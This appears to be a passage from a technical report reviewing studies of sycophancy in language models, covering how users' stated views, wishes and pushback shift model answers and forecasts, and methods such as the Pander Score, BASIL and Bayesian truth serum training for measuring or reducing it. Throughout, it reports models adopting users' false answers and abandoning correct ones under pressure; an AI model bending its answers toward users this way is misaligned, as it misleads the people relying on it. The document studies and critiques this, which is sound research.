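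Sometimes the user's influence is so large that it is hard to defend on any assumption. Shapira and colleagues measured shifts in probability for Llama 3.1 8B on easier questions with four or five options. When the user endorsed a wrong answer with a statement like "I believe the answer is B", the log-odds of that answer rose by 5.6 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 270. By the same reasoning, a shift that large would be appropriate for a source who is right about 99% of the time. The 99% figure is rough because output probabilities may be more extreme than any sensible measure of belief. The BASIL study turns comparisons with Bayes' rule into a proper test.

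#### Whether to call the effect social

In one arm of the frontier-model experiment, the user endorsed one wrong answer and another source endorsed a different one. Shapira and colleagues swapped the two answers between the user and the source so that neither had the more tempting answer more often. When the models changed their answer, they mostly sided with the source that seemed more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

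Another pair of arms differed only in who would see the answer. One prompt said that the user would see it and could respond, and the other said that only a private grader would see it. Both prompts added that only factual correctness counted. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both arms. To check that the models had processed the difference between the prompts, Shapira and colleagues included a side game in which one option earned points only if the user received the reply.

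These results rule out the idea that models defer only to users, and they count against the idea that models tailor factual answers to whoever will read them. But training on human ratings could still have taught models a general habit of agreeing with users, which would persist even when nobody will read the answer. Answers move more toward the user's view than toward a neutral third party's, which fits this explanation, although a model might also treat a first-hand opinion as better evidence than a friend's opinion reported secondhand.

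An experiment on a model's weights gives some support to the evidence-based account. Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to giving in to the user, and set 1,000 of its billions of weights to zero. On new questions, the model then gave in on 38% of answers, down from 57%, while zeroing 1,000 similar weights chosen at random changed nothing. Zeroing the selected weights also reduced the model's average shift toward correct answers from reliable sources, from 6.1 to 2.9 in log-odds. When they repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Two searches using different examples of sycophancy shared 70 to 85% of their weights, so the two behaviors overlap only partly.

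One result in their tables points the other way. They tested wishes, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B", as well as opinions. A wish is hardly evidence about a science question, so a model that responds only to evidence should mostly ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B gave in to wishes and opinions equally often, 58% of the time, while Qwen2.5 7B gave in to wishes 74% of the time and to opinions 51%. Some of the wishes, such as "Please let it be B", come close to an instruction, so the models may have been obeying the user more than flattering them, but in either case they weren't updating on evidence. Both are small models from 2024, and Shapira and colleagues did not test wishes on the four frontier models.

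Yao and colleagues studied the effect of training by testing 13 versions of open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, from raw text predictors that had never been trained on human ratings to finished assistants. Their prompts presented an option as the view of a professor, a stranger, or a user who admits to being wrong almost every time, as a random pick, or as a mention without endorsement. Every raw model gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, so this deference can't have begun with training on human ratings, though that training changed the size of the effect.

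Pushback after an answer had a different effect. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", raw models largely kept their answer, while every trained assistant dropped it more often than its raw predecessor did, even on questions where the two were equally certain. If the user named an alternative, most of the assistants gave up high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. A model weighing evidence would need stronger evidence to give up a high-confidence answer, so Yao and colleagues call this compliance.

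"Social" therefore describes pushback in conversation better than it describes a view stated in the opening prompt. The forecast tests in this report state the user's view in the opening prompt, so they could mostly be detecting a given model's misjudgment of evidence.

### Who speaks, and in what words

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, varied the speaker's claimed expertise and the grammatical person of the stated opinion. They gave seven open models of about 7 billion parameters questions from MMLU, an older four-option exam, together with an opinion that was always wrong. After a plain "I believe the right answer is…", the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Part of this is chance, because a model guessing at random would pick the user's answer a quarter of the time.

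In other arms the speaker was a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject, and either spoke as "I" or appeared as a third person ("A novice in high-school statistics…"). Averaged over the seven models, the rates of agreement were:

| Claimed expertise | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62.8% | 43.5% |
| Intermediate | 60.9% | 46.2% |
| Advanced | 62.3% | 48.1% |

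Wang and colleagues report that stating the view in the first person has an average effect of 13.6 percentage points, though the rates they list for each model and expertise level imply about 16. They conclude that expertise makes no difference because the models don't represent it internally.

The third-person results don't fit that conclusion. All four models trained to follow instructions agreed more often with a third-person expert than with a third-person beginner, by 6 to 11 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, agreed with beginners 24% of the time and with experts 35%. These models could evidently distinguish experts from beginners. When the speaker was the user, the same four models agreed with experts no more often than with beginners, and Llama 3.1 8B agreed with experts slightly less often.

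A model might reasonably discount people who call themselves experts. It has less reason to doubt a user who admits to having just started the subject, yet Llama 3.1 8B agreed with such users 49% of the time, twice as often as when the beginner was described in the third person. Differences in evidence can't easily explain that gap. It suggests that these small models agreed with users to some extent regardless of competence, which is closer to the social account. Recent models may behave differently. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, because changing "I" to "they" changed who held the opinion.

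*Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, varied the wording of an opinion but kept its holder the same. The researchers turned each of a set of yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine into ten statements. Some were bare assertions, some began "I believe" and some "I am convinced", and matching versions described what "the user" believes. Two language models graded the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

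Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale than replies to questions, which scored close to zero. Convictions drew more sycophancy than beliefs, and beliefs drew more than bare assertions. "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than "the user believes". Since both phrases attribute the same opinion to the same person, the difference can't come from the opinion's value as evidence. The effect of conviction is harder to interpret, because people who are sure of something are often more likely to be right.

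The 24-point gap probably overstates the effect of phrasing. A plain question contains no view for the model to flatter, so a grader will find little flattery in the answer. The topics also had no factually correct answer. A tester could find out whether phrasing moves a forecast by asking for a number in each arm and comparing the numbers directly.

### The Pander Score

Users often reveal what they think without stating a number, and models often answer in words. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt built a measure for this case in *Pander Score* (2026). They wrote 349 propositions in seven areas, including history, nutrition, paranormal claims and contested social science. One proposition is that daily social media use raises adolescent anxiety and depression by more than a stated amount. Two language models then wrote 11,172 realistic prompts, about 32 for each proposition, as if from believers,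 skeptics and people with no clear view.

Botas and colleagues sent every prompt to 18 models from eight developers and collected about 201,000 replies. Two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, estimated how likely the writer of each prompt and each reply seemed to think the proposition was. To make the estimates precise, they considered what a person who sincerely wrote the text would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true. Botas and colleagues averaged the two models' estimates and discarded the item if the two differed by more than 0.2.

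With v for the probability that the prompt expresses and c for the one that the reply expresses, the regression for each proposition p is

logit(c) = αₚ + βₚ logit(v) + ε

The logit of a probability x is its log-odds, ln[x / (1 − x)]. The score is 100 times the weighted average of the slopes βₚ, with more weight on propositions that have more usable prompts. At a score of 28, a model that would otherwise answer 50% answers about 60% to a user who seems 80% sure and 40% to a user who seems 20% sure. At a score of 70, those answers are 73% and 27%.

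The regression includes a separate intercept αₚ for each proposition because users' views and models' answers both tend to be correct. With a single intercept, models would appear to express more confidence where users do, even if the users' stated views had no effect on the answers. Separate intercepts rule out shared knowledge as the explanation by comparing answers to the same proposition under different user stances.

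Botas and colleagues calculated one score for conversational prompts, in which the user mostly wants an answer, and another for prompts that assign a task, such as writing a report that takes the proposition for granted. For both scores they kept only prompts where the user or others would be badly served by a false premise. These are the results for six flagship models in August 2026:

| Model | Conversation | Task |
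|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Claude Fable 5's conversational score was not clearly different from zero. All 18 models scored higher on tasks than in conversation, with task scores from 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84 for Grok 4.1 Fast. In one example, a user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health figure. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 made the sign with a corrected one. A model that gives honest forecasts in conversation may therefore still build a user's mistaken forecast into a budget or business plan.

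The ranking of the models is more dependable than their scores. Changing the judges or the mix of propositions barely affected the ranking. But in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on the prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. That difference is larger than most of the conversational scores above. Believers' and skeptics' prompts also differ in length, tone and purpose, so they are less closely matched than the arms in the UK AISI experiment.

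The score is meant to exclude justified updating. Botas and colleagues chose topics on which an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, told the prompt writers to avoid new evidence, and had the judges remove any prompt that contained some. If they succeeded, the model should give the user's view a weight close to zero, and a high score suggests it gives too much. The judges' filtering is hard to confirm. Of 77 prompts that people also rated, the judges flagged one for containing new evidence and the people flagged five others. Since both flagged so few, the careful choice of topics and prompts probably did more to keep evidence out than the filter.

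### Telling a model to ignore a view

Leaving the user's view in the prompt and asking the model to disregard it doesn't produce a reliable control answer, as Christian and Mazor (2026) show in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither. The answer to this last version is the decision the model makes without that information.

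The table gives the average distance from that blind answer, in log-odds of "yes", when the prompt did mention race and gender:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions reduced the tendency to favor particular groups, but they also changed the answers in other ways, such as making Qwen2.5 7B more likely to say "yes". Christian and Mazor found the same general pattern when they asked models to disregard the user's opinion. This didn't restore the answers the models gave without it, and sometimes made matters worse. The tester therefore can't skip the separate conversation, because a control answer obtained by instruction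 would be wrong by an unknown amount, and so would any weight calculated from it.

Instructions against sycophancy have also had mixed results. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested six models with prompts that take a claim for granted and found that such instructions can increase sycophancy. In the UK AISI experiment, telling the model not to be sycophantic helped less than turning the user's statement into a question before the model answered it.

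When Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy, the models became less responsive to users but also to reliable sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 in the frontier models).

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. A model can use it to send the prompt without the user's opinion and treat the copy's answer as a control. When Christian and Mazor directly supplied the answers given without the user's opinion, the models mostly adopted them, and sycophancy fell sharply.

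In a minority of cases, the models overrode the blind answer in the user's favor after seeing it, so an inability to work out that answer can't explain the change. Christian and Mazor regard these cases as knowing sycophancy. But a model that treats the user's opinion as evidence would also depart from the blind answer, and would be right to do so if the user was well informed.

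## Tests that need no outcomes

A tester cannot measure forecast errors on questions whose answers are many years away, such as the inflation rate for 2040, or on questions that no official statistic will ever settle, such as whether a particular action was immoral. The tester can still check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. The probabilities it states should obey the laws of probability, and its answers should change only in response to something new.

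### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL for this situation. Suppose the question is whether a negotiation will end in a deal (X), and the evidence is that the seller has cut the price (E). The model states how likely a deal is before the price cut, how likely a price cut is if a deal is coming, and how likely it is if no deal is coming. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a deal that these three answers imply:

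P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))]

If the three answers are 40%, 60% and 30%, the implied probability is 0.24/0.42, or 57%. The tester also asks the model directly how likely a deal is given the price cut, and compares the answer with 57%.

The model answers this direct question in three arms. The prompt contains no opinion, the opinion of a named third party who expects a deal, or the same opinion from the user. BASIL's *descriptive* measure is the change in the log-odds of the answer from one arm to another. Its *normative* measure is the change in the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the model's answers and the probabilities implied by Bayes' rule.

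Atwell and colleagues used three tasks: predicting how a half-finished conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether an action is acceptable in a given culture. In the cultural task, the evidence was the country. A GPT model wrote the evidence for the other two. The table gives their results from asking for each probability once.

| Model | Shift toward third party's view (log-odds) | Further shift when the view is the user's | Distance from Bayes, no opinion | Distance from Bayes, user's opinion |
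|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Every model moved further when the opinion was the user's than when it was someone else's. The extra shift would take an answer of 50% to 76% in Llama 3.2 1B, but only to 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini moved mostly because someone held the opinion, regardless of whether that person was the user.

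The last two columns show that even before the user offered an opinion, the models' answers were typically 20 to 45 percentage points away from what their own probabilities implied. The user's opinion increased that distance by at most 6 points, and in two models reduced it.

#### How a pull toward the user can reduce the error

In the negotiation example, the implied probability is 57%. If the user expects a deal and this raises the answer by 6 points, a model that under-updates might go from 50% to 56%, which reduces its distance from 57% from 7 points to 1. A model that over-updates might go from 65% to 71%, which increases its distance from 8 points to 14. Atwell and colleagues call the first case a "compensatory distortion" because one fault happens to offset another. If the user had expected no deal, a 6-point shift downward would have taken the under-updating model's answer from 50%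 to 44%, further from 57%.

Atwell and colleagues report that errors rose among over-updated answers and fell among under-updated ones. This is nearly true by construction, because they looked at cases where the user's opinion had raised the answer. Raising an answer that is already too high always increases its error, and raising one that is too low reduces the error unless the new answer overshoots by more than the original shortfall. The overall change in error is more informative, and it was small or inconsistent in sign.

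A bigger problem is that the implied probability accounts for the price cut but not for the user's opinion. If the user is well informed, a model that gives the opinion the right weight will move away from 57%, and the normative measure will count this as an error. A tester could fix this by also asking the model how likely a user like this one is to expect a deal if one is coming, and how likely if one isn't. If the answers are 70% and 50%, the opinion should multiply the odds by 1.4, which raises 57% to 65%. Only a shift beyond 65% would then be inconsistent with the model's own estimates about the user.

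The descriptive measure can also improve for the wrong reason. When Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent answers, the extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift toward third parties rose from about zero to 0.66, so the extra shift fell partly because the model had started following third parties too.

BASIL also depends on the model stating a number. Botas and colleagues object that such numbers vary with how the tester asks for them and may not match the confidence the same model conveys in ordinary prose.

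### Why a rational revision is unpredictable

If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, you should be more confident today. The negotiation example shows why. The model's answers imply that the seller will cut the price with a probability of 0.42. If that happens, the probability of a deal rises from 40% to 57%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.16/0.58, or 28%. Weighting the two results by their chances gives

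0.42 × 57.1% + 0.58 × 27.6% = 40%

which is the prior again. This holds for any evidence, because the two terms are the probability of a deal with a price cut and the probability of a deal without one, and together they make up the probability of a deal. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a test. They regress the change in a model's belief on the belief it started with:

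b_posterior − b_prior = β₀ + β₁ b_prior + ε

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that high probabilities tend to fall and low ones to rise.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. A second model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed. When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.04 per reasoning step on forecasts, 0.09 on paper decisions and 0.10 on contested opinions. At 0.04, a forecast that starts at 80% and one that starts at 30%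 move about 2 points further apart with each step. When a model debated a copy of itself about the forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes was clearly different from zero.

A positive slope could also come from cautious first answers that become firmer with further reasoning, which might be an improvement. He et al. found some evidence against this benign explanation, because the combinations with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts. They found no such link for the paper decisions.

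#### Noise in the starting belief

Noise in the measured beliefs pushes this slope down, as it did in Clements's revision test. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that this noise gives even a perfectly rational agent a negative slope. They remove the bias by using the belief from one step earlier as an instrumental variable. In a simulation with a rational agent, the ordinary slope was −0.035 and the corrected slope was 0.002.

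Noise therefore can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found. But Akke and colleagues found negative slopes even after the correction, in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models chose chemistry and protein experiments in rounds and received the results after each round. The models in the earlier study received no new data and had only their own reasoning. The two findings are compatible because a model may revise its first answer too little when it only reasons, yet still overreact to new data.

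The regression also differs from the theorem because it uses the evidence that actually turns up, while the theorem averages over possible evidence, weighted by the model's own probabilities. If a model's priors are all too extreme, the evidence will pull them back toward the middle, and the slope will be negative even if the model applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

### Does the stated view predict the revision?

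He et al. suggest extending their score to sycophancy. One way is to use the user's number as the predictor. The model has already seen that number in the prompt, so the number shouldn't predict how the answer will change when new evidence arrives.

The tester asks the question with the user's view in the prompt, then asks it in a new conversation with the same view and an additional piece of evidence. Let b₁ and b₂ be the model's beliefs before and after the evidence, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the amounts of bending. Subtracting the first report from the second gives

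r₂ − r₁ = (1 − λ₂)(b₂ − b₁) + (λ₁ − λ₂)(b₁ − u)

If the model is rational, its change in belief, b₂ − b₁, is unpredictable. If the tester draws the users' numbers, u, at random and tells the model they are worthless, regressing b₂ − b₁ on u gives a slope of −(λ₁ − λ₂).

On the earlier turnout question, a model with a belief of 60 and bending of 0.2 reports 64 to a user who says 80 and 56 to a user who says 40. A new poll then raises the belief to 65 and, because the model now has firmer evidence, its bending falls to 0.1. The reports become 66.5 and 62.5, so the same poll has raised the first by 2.5 points and the second by 6.5. The revision is 4 points smaller when the user's number is 40 points higher, so the slope is −0.1, which equals the change in bending.

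The negative slope shows that the first answers were too close to the users' numbers and that the evidence partly corrected this. As in the earlier regressions, using the randomly drawn numbers instead of the gap avoids bias from random variation in the answers.

The test detects only changes in bending, which is its main weakness. If λ stays at 0.2, the reports after the poll are 68 and 60. Both have risen by 4 points, so the slope is zero and a badly bent model passes. The test works best with evidence strong enough to leave little room for bending. If the evidence settles the question and the model reports the answer, λ₂ is zero and the slope is −λ₁, the same as in the regression of forecast errors on random numbers.

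A sincere model can also fail the test. Suppose it gives the random number a weight of 0.3 because it takes the user to be informed, then lowers the weight to 0.2 when the poll arrives, which would be correct under Bayes' rule if the user were informed. The slope is again −0.1. It would be zero with real users whose views deserved those weights.

### Using the model's other answers in place of the truth

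Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share of respondents who gave it / predicted share)

so it pays to give an answer that is more common than people predicted. There is a separate reward for predicting the shares accurately. Honesty pays because people take their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who honestly believes an answer expects it to be more common than the average respondent does, and therefore expects it to earn a positive score.

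In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) apply this to a model's own answers. They ask one model the same true-or-false question 64 times, with the user's opinion in the prompt, and treat the 64 responses as the survey. Suppose the user insists on "true", 24 responses agree, 40 answer "false", and all 64 predict an even split. "False" then scores ln(0.625/0.5), or 0.22, and "true" scores ln(0.375/0.5), or −0.29. Training on these scores makes "false" more likely without anyone looking up the correct answer.

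This works only if the predictions are good. If the predicted share of "true" answers had been only 30%, "true" would have been the surprisingly common answer, and the training would have rewarded agreement with the user.

After this training, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer under the user's influence on 4% of test questions, down from 23%. Its accuracy on questions that included the user's opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B showed no significant improvement on the same questions.

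#### Are the samples independent signals?

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, a response that follows the user's view scores lower on average than an honest one. The proof assumes that each response reflects a private signal, drawn independently from the model's truthful belief about the answer. This is reasonable in a narrow sense, because the 64 responses come from separate runs with the same weights and prompt, and no run has access to the other responses.

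But people in a survey have usually had different experiences, while these responses differ only through random sampling. More samples show what the model tends to answer but add little evidence about whether that answer is true, as with the repeated answers that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected.

#### Does sycophancy enter only at the end?

The proof for a group that contains sycophantic responses also assumes that the user's opinion affects only the final answer. Each response repeats the user's view with some probability, and otherwise reports a signal that the user hasn't influenced. Mytsyk and colleagues support this assumption with transcripts in which the model reasons toward one answer but gives the other in the last line.

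Such transcripts show that this sometimes happens, but the user's opinion could also change the reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning concludes "false" 80% of the time when it hasn't seen the user's opinion, but only 40% of the time after the user says "true". By the method's definitions, that 40% is the honest belief, and there is no sycophancy to remove. Mytsyk and colleagues themselves cite Wang and colleagues' finding that sycophancy involves both a late shift in a model's output and deeper changes in its internal representations.

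Their results also leave some doubt about why the training worked. When they rewarded only the accuracy of the predictions, which ignores the answer a response gives, the share of changed answers still fell by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Their theory doesn't explain this. When they rewarded only surprisingly common answers, the model collapsed onto a single answer. In one format it then almost never changed its answer under pressure, but this wasn't a real improvement, because its accuracy on the validation questions had fallen to about 50%.

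### Coherent but wrong

Mytsyk and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of correctness, since the same reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs. All the tests in this section share that limit. A forecaster's beliefs can be coherent but wrong, such as the certainty that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

In practice, coherence and accuracy often go together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return falling in a certain range. In one case, gpt-oss-120b gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40.0% and 38.3%, but gave the combined range 81.7% instead of their sum, 78.3%. Someone betting at those odds could profit whatever the stock did. Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit. The more coherent models were generally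 more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But incoherence varied by a factor of about 100 between models, while their average squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

A user's opinion can make a model's forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added a note in which the user says they know little about forecasting but have a gut feeling of around 70%, and the incoherence of gpt-oss-120b rose significantly. They attached the same note to every event, including opposite events. If a model thinks an event has a 30% chance and moves a fifth of the way toward 70%, it reports 38%. It already thinks the opposite event has a 70% chance, so it reports 70% for that, and the two add up to 108%. However, each question came in its own conversation, so a model that sincerely treated each gut feeling as evidence could also give probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

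These checks can miss a pull toward a user whose probabilities are coherent. If the user gives the event 70% and its opposite 30%, the model's shifted answers are 38% and 62%, which add up to 100%. Any fixed mixture of two coherent sets of probabilities is coherent, so a model can shift every answer toward such a user by the same proportion and pass every check.

A check against Bayes' rule also misses bias in the prior. Suppose the user's optimism raises the model's prior for a deal from 40% to 50%, while its estimates of the probability of a price cut stay at 60% with a deal and 30% without one. After a price cut, Bayes' rule then gives a 67% probability of a deal instead of 57%. A model that reports 67% has a normative error of zero, although its answer is 10 points too high. A tester can ask for the prior before mentioning the user's view, but in an ordinary conversation the user may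 have revealed that view in the first message.

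## Language model forecasts checked against outcomes

A language model's forecasts can be coherent and still err in a predictable direction, even when the user has stated no view. A tester who doesn't know about these errors may attribute them to the user's influence when the model would have made them anyway.

### Forecasts made without a stated view

Simulated data are useful because the tester knows the best possible forecast. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B the last 40 values of a random series and asked it to forecast the next two. Each value in the series was the previous one multiplied by a fixed number, called the persistence, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. The best forecast is always zero at a persistence of 0, because past values don't help predict future ones, and is the latest value at a persistence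 of 1. Gao and colleagues used six levels of persistence from 0 to 1.

The model forecast again after each new value, so it predicted every value twice, first two steps ahead and then one step ahead. The difference between the two forecasts is the revision. The revision is known before the outcome, so it shouldn't predict the error. But when Gao and colleagues regressed the errors on the revisions, the slope was negative at all six levels of persistence, from −0.456 at a persistence of 0 to −0.260 at a persistence of 1. With a slope of −0.456, when the model raises its forecast by 10 points, the outcome falls about 4.6 points short of the new forecast on average, because the model has overreacted to the latest value. Human volunteers showed the same pattern in the 2023 experiment on which this one was based.

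The slopes don't show how large the overreaction was. At a persistence of 0, any movement in the forecasts is a mistake. Models whose forecasts move by 1 point and by 20 points would both have a slope of −0.5, as long as each model's one-step and two-step forecasts vary equally. At higher persistence, part of each revision is justified, which brings the slope closer to zero. Random errors of a constant size would therefore also produce slopes that move closer to zero as persistence rises, so the resemblance to human behavior is weaker evidence than it looks.

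The format of the question may also have contributed to the apparent overreaction. Gao and colleagues asked the model how much the series would change rather than what its next value would be. If the latest value is 20 and persistence is 0, the best forecast of the next value is 0, so the right answer is a fall of 20. A cautious answer, such as a fall of 10, implies a next value of 10, which looks like overreaction to the latest value.

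Telling the model to think like a sophisticated rational investor hardly changed the slopes. A warning about extrapolation moved them somewhat closer to zero, but all six remained clearly negative. Training the model on about 30,000 examples of the best forecast brought the slopes to between −0.073 and −0.027, and none was distinguishable from zero.

Larger models did better in a similar experiment. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed models charts of the same kind of series and worked out how much persistence their forecasts implied. For GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the persistence implied by one-step forecasts was close to the true value. These models overstated persistence in five-step forecasts, and smaller models from the same companies overstated it even one step ahead. Giving the large models the equation behind the series made their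 one-step forecasts worse. All the models tested are several generations old, so current ones may make smaller errors, but a tester should still check short and long horizons separately.

If users also follow the latest news, a model's overreaction to that news can look exactly like bending toward the user. Suppose the latest value is 20, persistence is 0, and the user expects another 20. A model that ignores the user but overreacts to the latest value forecasts 8, while outcomes average 0. The error is −8 and the gap is −12, so the ratio is 0.67, which wrongly implies bending of 0.4.

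A control answer reveals the mistake, but only if the tester reports both weights. The control answer is also 8, so w, the weight the model gave the user's view, is zero. The justified weight, w*, is −0.67, because moving away from the user's number would have improved the forecast. A tester who reported only the excess weight, w − w*, would report 0.67 for a model that gave the user's view no weight.

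#### Overstating whatever the question names

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of a success, such as passing an exam, and separately for the probability of the matching failure. The two should add up to 100%. The total was too high for 14 of the models, by 4 to 17 points on average. It was about 5 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 8 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the scenario stated the true rate, every model repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared.

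Cho and Koshiyama call a high total "optimism" and a low total "pessimism". I doubt the measure supports those labels. The total is the same whichever of the two events is the good one, so it can't distinguish optimism from a habit of overstating the likelihood of any event the question names. The scenarios are also invented, so there are no outcomes that could settle which it is.

Either habit could be mistaken for bending toward the user's view. People often ask about the outcome they expect ("Will my startup succeed?"). If a model adds 5 points to the probability of whatever outcome the question names, its answers will lean toward what users expect even if their expectations don't affect it. An intercept absorbs this error if it is the same on every question. Asking half the questions about the opposite outcome is safer, because the error then pushes toward the user's view in one half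 and away from it in the other.

### Analysts and crowds in the prompt

Most studies that put someone's estimate in the prompt use a professional consensus, an analyst's opinion or a market price. A consensus usually deserves more weight than one user's opinion because individual errors partly cancel out in an average. In the earlier turnout question, the best answer after a user says 80 is 64 if the errors are independent. If the 80 comes from a crowd whose typical error is 8 points, instead of the user's 20, the best answer is about 72. That same answer would be much too high if the 80 came from the user. Studies showing that models follow a consensus therefore don't show that models defer too much to users.

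#### Company earnings

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, nearly repeated the classic tests of stock analysts on language models. They gave 13 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the management discussion from US companies' quarterly filings and the average of the analysts' forecasts, then asked for the next quarter's earnings per share. In one version the model gave its own forecast, and in the other it adjusted the analysts' average, with instructions to keep the adjustment near zero unless the filing contained strong evidence.

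Asking for an adjustment instead of a direct forecast raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%. Both versions showed the model the consensus, so this rise measures the effect of the answer format and its accompanying instructions, not the effect of seeing the consensus. In the direct version, most forecasts fell outside the analysts' range even though the model was shown the analysts' average. The strongest models beat the median analyst only about 40 to 43% of the time. This pattern looks more like neglect of the consensus than herding.

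The adjusted forecasts' average absolute error against reported earnings was 10.798 higher than that of the direct forecasts, but Wang and colleagues don't give a unit. If the unit is dollars per share, the figure is hard to explain. The prompt limited the adjustment to $3 in either direction, so a forecast within that limit could be at most $3 less accurate than the analysts' average. The analysts' average would then have to be at least $7.80 less accurate than the direct forecasts, even though those were usually less accurate than the median analyst's. A few extreme cases could produce such a figure, or the unit may be something else, such as cents. The share of forecasts that beat the median analyst barely changed, so the typical forecast may not have become much worse.

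Neither result measures excess weight. The model's forecasts could be close to the analysts' without being pulled toward them, and the average error doesn't show in which direction the forecasts missed. The gap regression would be a better test, and the dataset contains everything needed to run it.

#### One analyst's rating

In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) studied how a single analyst's opinion affects a model's rating of a stock. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each opening with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating of the stock. Models read each report with the rating, without it, or with a false rating in its place, and then gave their own rating.

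GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 94.6% of the time when the report included the rating and 87.4% when it didn't. The difference is small because the rest of the report argues for the same conclusion. When the report contained a false rating, GPT-5 adopted it 33.5% of the time. Without any rating, it disagreed with the analyst 12.6% of the time, so it would have chosen the false rating at most that often. One false sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens therefore changed at least a fifth of its answers. Across all the models, the average rate of adopting false ratings was 38% according to the figures Hu and Zhao list, although they write that it was about 30%.

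Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with later stock returns, which they sorted into 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. The analysts were right 33% of the time. GPT-5 was right 33.0% of the time with the analyst's rating and 33.6% without it. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time, so both the analysts and the model showed little skill at predicting returns. When a model's own judgement is no better than the opinion in the prompt, it can copy that opinion without losing accuracy, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the model wasn't influenced by the opinion.

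#### Crowds and markets

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* included a condition in which three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, saw the current Metaculus crowd forecast along with a news item. Seeing the forecast didn't measurably improve the match between the models' revisions and the crowd's. The study scored the models against the crowd's movements, not outcomes, and the models had to answer on a scale from 1 to 10. If the crowd moved from 61% to 64%, a model that copied it as closely as the scale allowed would answer 6 both times and appear not to have moved. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much weight these models gave the crowd.

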